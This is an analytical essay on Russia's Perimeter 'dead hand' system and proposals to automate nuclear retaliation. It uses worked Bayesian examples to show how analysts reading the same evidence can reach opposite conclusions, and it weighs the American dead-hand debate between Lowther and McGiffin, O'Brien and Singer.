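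The same interview with Yesin produced opposite headlines. Interfax reported that Russia had modernised Perimeter, while Pravda's English site said that without the treaty the United States could easily destroy Russia's nuclear weapons. News reports also overstated Yesin's former position. Interfax called him a former chief of the missile forces, and Warrior Maven wrote that he had commanded them. He had instead led their Main Staff from 1994 to 1996, and had left that post more than 20 years before the interview.

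During an online quarrel with Trump on 31 July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, told Trump to remember how dangerous the "dead hand" could be, and in the same phrase described it as something that does not exist in nature. Some English reports translated this as the "fabled" Dead Hand, which hides that Medvedev was threatening Trump with a weapon while joking that it wasn't real. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move, in case the statements were more than words. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, later said that everyone should be very careful with nuclear rhetoric.

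Analysts can read these remarks as disclosure. Karakayev commanded the missile forces and would have known whether Perimeter was on duty. Yesin's account seems too gloomy for a bluff, because someone trying to frighten Washington would hardly volunteer that few missiles would be left to launch. Theodore Postol, an American specialist on missile defence, also says Russia probably has an automated system for nuclear retaliation, in Standard's interview *The US anti-missile system would not intercept a single Russian nuclear warhead*.

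The remarks also make sense as attempts to deter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) uses a line from the film *Dr. Strangelove* to make the point that a secret system cannot frighten anyone. By 2011 Perimeter's existence was well known, and Moscow lost little by confirming it. Yesin also had a political purpose. He was arguing that Russia should give up its doctrine of retaliation and plan to strike first if American missiles returned to Europe. His gloomy remark about surviving missiles supported that argument, so it is weaker evidence of his honesty than it first appears.

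These readings are compatible, since a true statement can also be a threat. They differ because analysts suspect the Russians of exaggerating different things.

Russian officials are unlikely to have made up Perimeter, since it was tested in 1984 and retired insiders have described it. They could more easily exaggerate its condition, because outsiders cannot inspect it. Yesin's claim that the system is "even improved" could mean anything from new software to new batteries.

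Other Russian accounts conflict on whether the system stayed in service. In an article for Komsomolskaya Pravda that Russian Defense Policy summarises, a retired colonel, Mikhail Timoshenko, writes that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995 under an arms control treaty. Karakayev told the same newspaper that it was on duty. Both could be right if, as an article in Military Review says, the original command rocket left service in June 1995 but a newer one, based on the Topol missile, had gone on duty in December 1990. The Military Review article is anonymous and contradicts itself about the dates, so this is only a possible explanation.

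Timoshenko is also more explicit about automation than any of the three officials. He writes that Perimeter assessed the situation and made decisions independently, although many conditions could block it from operating. An analyst who quotes him as a Russian source for automated launch must either trust his account of how the system worked while rejecting his claim that Russia retired it in 1995, or accept that he was describing a system no longer in service. According to Russian Defense Policy, he probably had some first-hand experience, but the article mentions none.

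The officials said very little about the most important question, whether a machine or a crew makes the final decision. Yesin did not describe how anyone activates the system or whether sensors can trigger it, and Medvedev gave no technical details. Karakayev addressed the question only if Nosovsky reported his words accurately. Their remarks are good evidence that Russia has kept some form of Perimeter, but not that it has automated the launch decision. Moscow can benefit from fear of an automated system without lying about it, because foreign journalists often describe Perimeter as automatic on their own.

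## How do prior beliefs produce opposite readings?

When a Russian general says that Perimeter works, or a search of Chinese military tenders turns up no nuclear projects, two competent analysts can become more confident of opposite conclusions. Sometimes one of them is biased, but this can also happen when both reason correctly and hold different beliefs about how the evidence came about.

### How evidence should change an estimate

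Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after learning something new. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated probability of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

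Suppose a sceptic gives a 5 per cent chance that a country has automated launch, and a more worried colleague gives 50 per cent. Both then learn something that they agree is three times as likely if the system exists as if it doesn't. The sceptic rises to 14 per cent and the colleague to 75 per cent, so they move in the same direction but remain far apart. Four more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would nearly close the gap, taking them to 93 per cent and over 99 per cent. Analysts of nuclear automation rarely get that much independent evidence, so their conclusions depend heavily on their starting points.

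If an analyst's starting belief in a risk is zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Singer comes close to this when he says that Biden and Xi would never have considered letting AI decide on a launch. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* also expects leaders to refuse, but leaves some room for doubt because the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

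Different starting beliefs can therefore keep analysts from agreeing, but the same evidence will move them in opposite directions only if they also disagree about what it means. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) illustrates this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two spectators, Alice and Bob, agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is. Neither has reasoned badly, although one of them is wrong about who is playing white.

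Jern and colleagues prove that if two people agree on how the evidence depends on the claim, seeing that evidence must shift their beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can diverge if a third factor, such as who is playing white in a chess game, also affects the evidence and they hold different beliefs about that factor. When Jern and colleagues ran simulations with randomly chosen probabilities, the arrangements that allowed divergence produced it in only about 5 to 12 per cent of trials.

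### Whether to believe an official

In disputes about secret weapons, the third factor is often the honesty of a source. Suppose two analysts both give a 20 per cent chance that a country has an automated launch system, and an official then says it has one. The table shows how likely the official would be to say this. The numbers in this example and those below are invented.

| Type of official | Says so if the system exists | Says so if it does not |
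|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 5% |
| Bluffing | 50% | 70% |

An honest official sometimes stays silent about a real system and very occasionally makes a mistake. A bluffing official is more likely to claim a system when none exists than when one does, because a government without one has more to gain from pretending and a government with one may prefer to keep it secret.

One analyst is 90 per cent sure that the official is honest. For this analyst, the chance of hearing the claim if the system exists is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.77. If the system does not exist, the chance is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.7, or 0.115. The likelihood ratio is about 6.7, which raises the analyst's estimate of the probability that the system exists from 20 to about 63 per cent.

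The other analyst is only 10 per cent sure that the official is honest. The same calculation gives 0.53 and 0.635, a ratio of about 0.83, which lowers the estimate to about 17 per cent. The analysts began with the same estimate, heard the same sentence and used the same table, but their final estimates differed by 46 percentage points.

With these numbers, the estimate should fall only if the analyst thinks the official is less than 21 per cent likely to be honest. Even the suspicious analyst's estimate would rise slightly, to 22 per cent, if a bluffing official would make the claim 70 per cent of the time whether or not the system existed. An analyst who treats a boast as evidence against a weapon therefore has to believe that bluffers boast more when they have nothing. That may be true of some governments, but the analyst needs separate evidence for it.

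The claim should also make both analysts trust the official less, because they thought the system probably did not exist and so had not expected an honest official to say it did. The trusting analyst's confidence in the official's honesty falls from 90 to 73 per cent, and the suspicious analyst's from 10 to about 3 per cent.

### What silence is worth

Finding nothing is also evidence, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to find something that existed. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a country has a secret project to automate launch, then searches a large collection of military documents and finds no trace of it. The analyst assumes the search was certain to find nothing if there was no project.

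| Chance that a real project would appear | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 19% |
| 80% | 0.20 | 5% |

Analysts who disagree about the Chinese tenders mostly disagree about which row applies. Unlike the two analysts who heard the official, both sides should lower their estimates, though by different amounts.

Silence would raise the estimate only if it were more likely with a secret project than without one. That could happen if the military normally advertised harmless work on nuclear command and removed every mention of the subject once a secret project began. If the chance of finding nothing were 95 per cent with a project and 60 per cent without one, silence would raise the estimate from 20 to 28 per cent. An analyst who makes this argument needs to show that such advertisements used to appear and then stopped, because silence is very weak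 evidence if the subject was never advertised.

### Party control and decapitation as background beliefs

A belief about Party control can have the same effect as a belief about an official's honesty. Suppose two analysts each think there is a 20 per cent chance that China is working on automated launch, and then learn that Xi has purged his senior generals.

Suppose two analysts each see a 20 per cent chance that Xi is automating, and then he purges his generals. The first accepts the argument from control, which holds that a leader willing to automate is probably relaxed about sharing power and so less likely to purge his generals. This analyst had put the chance of a purge at 30 per cent if Xi is automating and 60 per cent if he isn't. The second accepts the argument from distrust and reverses the two figures. If each is 90 per cent sure of their own theory and gives the rival theory the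 other 10 per cent, the purge lowers the first analyst's estimate that Xi is automating to 13 per cent and raises the second's to 30 per cent.

Analysts of Russia can disagree in the same way because of their beliefs about decapitation. If Moscow modernises Perimeter, an analyst who thinks Russian leaders trust its crew may lower their estimate of the chance of automated launch. An analyst who thinks the leaders distrust the crew sees the same work as preparation for removing the crew.

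In practice, analysts with different background beliefs would rarely start from the same estimate. Someone who thinks Xi sees machines as replacements for generals would probably have started above 20 per cent. Jern and colleagues describe cases like this, in which a person's general outlook affects both their starting belief and how they read the evidence. This may be why different starting beliefs seem to push people apart, even though such differences cannot do so on their own.

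In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that engineers had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents more certain that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues use this study as an example and suggest a possible but unproven explanation. The supporters may have seen breakdowns as inevitable and judged a plant by whether it contained them, while the opponents may have seen any breakdown as dangerous.

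Analysts can also draw opposite lessons from the Soviet false alarm of 1983, even when they agree on what happened in Petrov's bunker. Those who believe warning systems are bound to produce false alarms can take the incident as evidence that the procedures worked, because officers caught the error. Others, who believe a safe system would not produce such an alarm, can take it as evidence that the world was lucky.

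The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, describes two outlooks that affect how people read an adversary's behaviour. In the deterrence model, the great danger is that an aggressor will think its opponents are weak. In the spiral model, each side arms out of fear and mistakes the other's fear for aggression. If China refuses to discuss its nuclear command system, an analyst who accepts the deterrence model may infer that Beijing is protecting an advantage, while one who accepts the spiral model may infer that it is hiding a weakness. The choice of model may affect dozens of judgments, so analysts who disagree about one piece of evidence often disagree about most of the others.

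### When disagreement becomes error

Some disagreements come from errors in reasoning, and a common one is counting the same evidence more than once. Suppose the trusting analyst reads the official's claim in three newspapers, all quoting the same speech, and treats each report as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6.7. The estimate rises to 99 per cent, when it should have stopped at 63. If the suspicious analyst makes the same mistake, the estimate falls to 13 per cent instead of 17. Double counting has widened the gap between them from a reasonable 46 points to 86. Writers on Perimeter can easily make this mistake because so many accounts go back to the same few witnesses.

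Another mistake is to treat every outcome as evidence for the same conclusion. If one outcome would raise an estimate, the opposite outcome must lower it, though perhaps only slightly. The suspicious analyst, whose estimate falls to 17 per cent if the official claims the system exists, must raise it to 24 per cent if the official makes no such claim. An analyst who dismisses the claim as a bluff and also finds silence reassuring breaks this rule. So does one who treats China's refusal to promise human control as a sign of a secret programme, then treats the later promise as a trick that confirms it.

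*Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, by the philosopher Kevin Dorst, explains the general principle that people who follow Bayes' rule cannot expect their opinions to drift in a predictable direction. In the search that had an 80 per cent chance of finding a project if one existed, the analyst has a 16 per cent chance of finding a project and becoming certain, and an 84 per cent chance of finding nothing and lowering their estimate to about 5 per cent. Weighted by their chances, those two results average 20 per cent, the analyst's starting estimate. An analyst who knows beforehand that any new document will increase their alarm should either be more alarmed already or admit that the documents aren't affecting their opinion.

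Dorst thinks people's opinions often drift predictably, and argues in *Rational Polarization* that this can be rational if we relax the standard assumptions. Even if he is right, an analyst who would reach the same conclusion whatever the evidence showed gives readers no reason to treat that evidence as support for it.

Selecting only evidence that fits a prior belief can cause the same problem before anyone interprets it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for assessing the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it mainly data that confirmed their belief in American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in late 1983, when Moscow put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. The program could have misled officials even if it had followed its rules perfectly, because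 they chose its data.

People can also change their beliefs too little in response to evidence. *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues with 314 American adults. Participants judged which type of disease a fictional patient had, using figures on how common each disease was and two conflicting test results. In one condition, a perfect reasoner who began 65 per cent sure of either type should have become 83 per cent sure of it.

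In that condition, 45 per cent of participants became more confident in their original belief, compared with 31 per cent in a control group whose results should not have changed anyone's mind. But the average change in confidence did not differ significantly from the control group's. Gelpí and colleagues think participants polarised less than they should have because people can consider only a few possibilities at once. The task had no political stakes, so experts defending a published forecast might behave differently. Still, an analyst whose view hardly changes may look balanced while failing to follow the evidence.

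According to Wikisum's summary of *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis observes that people forget that one piece of evidence may support opposing views. Using likelihood ratios guards against this because the analyst must estimate how likely the evidence would be if the favoured claim were false. Many arguments about nuclear automation omit this step. They show that a purge, a bunker or a boast fits the favoured theory, but not how well it fits the alternative.

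### Why equal probabilities can lead to different advice

Analysts who agree on the probability of automated launch may still disagree about what to do if they expect it to cause different losses. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit. If it would prevent a loss of 20 units, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is greater than 1/20, or 5 per cent. If the loss would be only 4 units, the threshold is 25 per cent. If two analysts both put the probability at 20 per cent, the one who expects the larger loss would recommend the precaution and the other would advise against it.

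The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If it prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. The threshold also rises if the precaution creates a danger of its own. A 1 per cent chance of causing an accident with a loss of 100 doubles the precaution's total expected cost from 1 to 2, which also raises the threshold from 5 to 10 per cent.

### An American dead hand

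Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear command to American officers, made the best-known argument for a Western version of Perimeter. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, warned that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles might leave a president with six minutes at most to decide on a response. They discussed four solutions:

- forces that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate
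- a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent
- weapons placed near an adversary's borders, to put it under the same time pressure and push it towards arms control
- an AI command system that would detect an attack and choose among responses approved in advance

They wrote cautiously that the United States "may need" such an AI system, and that their main concern was the shrinking time to decide, whichever solution Washington chose. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had turned the article into a straw man.

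Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin were much firmer. In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), they propose that each new president go through a set of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack under way. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on during a crisis and announce to the enemy, the system would select that response and authorise it. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on what the sensors showed, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

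Lowther and McGiffin say this design avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has already decided. But the automatic mode still automates the launch, since the president would have chosen responses to imagined attacks before the actual one happened.

In *Whither Skynet*, O'Brien (2019) disputes nearly every figure in their implied calculation. He thinks the new Russian weapons barely change the probability of a successful surprise attack. Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower than a ballistic missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon underwater drone could hardly reach the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast do endanger Washington, but they have for decades.

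O'Brien also expects automation to cost more than Lowther and McGiffin suppose. They mention a computer that mastered the board game Go, but Go players can see every piece. A wartime enemy would feed American sensors false data and attack the links between them. He lists cheaper alternatives, such as mobile command posts, letters of last resort on submarines and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft.

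His best argument is probably that there are alternatives. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a loss of 20, so the expected loss is 4. A dead hand that cost 1 and always worked would seem well worth it. But if cheaper measures had already removed 80 per cent of the danger, the remaining expected loss would be only 0.8, less than the dead hand would cost. Lowther and McGiffin need to show that their system is better than the next best option, not just than doing nothing.

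The two sides also interpret the same Russian weapons differently because they start from different beliefs. Lowther and McGiffin write that Russia and China do not face the moral dilemmas that trouble Americans, and see the new weapons as a way to make Washington give in. O'Brien thinks Moscow built them to get past American missile defences, because it fears that precision weapons combined with those defences could allow an American first strike. If he is right, an American dead hand meant to counter these weapons might increase the fear that led Moscow to build them. Schwartz and Horowitz, who found that automated threats have some coercive benefit, still advise NATO countries not to build such systems.

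### Singer's call to redirect attention

Singer wants governments and funders to focus less on the fear that AI will launch nuclear weapons and more on arms racing, misperception and weapons that leave less time to decide, mainly because he thinks automated launch is extremely unlikely. But a nuclear war would be so destructive that even a small chance of one could justify a modest precaution.

Schwartz and Horowitz also think most leaders are unlikely to automate launch, yet they recommend an international ban, a threat of sanctions against states that build such systems, and NATO exercises on how to respond to automated threats. Singer dismisses "purely symbolic measures" to keep AI away from nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that compliance with a ban might be impossible to verify, but think a formal promise would give states more to lose by cheating.

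Suppose both sides put the chance of a loss of 100 at 2 per cent, which makes the expected loss 2. If negotiating a ban takes effort worth 0.1 on the same scale, it is worth doing if it reduces the risk by a tenth, which saves 0.2, but not if it reduces the risk by only a fiftieth, which saves 0.04. Singer and his critics could therefore agree completely about what Xi and Putin are likely to do and still disagree about the ban, because they disagree about whether promises affect governments.

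Singer's case is stronger when he argues about priorities. Diplomats and researchers have limited time, so a precaution can be worthwhile and still be a worse use of that time than something else. That comparison depends on how much good his alternatives would do. He would prioritize regulating hypersonic weapons, because he thinks they leave leaders too little time to decide. Lowther and McGiffin share this fear and conclude that Washington may need to automate its response. If O'Brien is right about long-range gliders, both proposals lose much of their benefit, though Singer's concerns about arms racing and misperception would remain.
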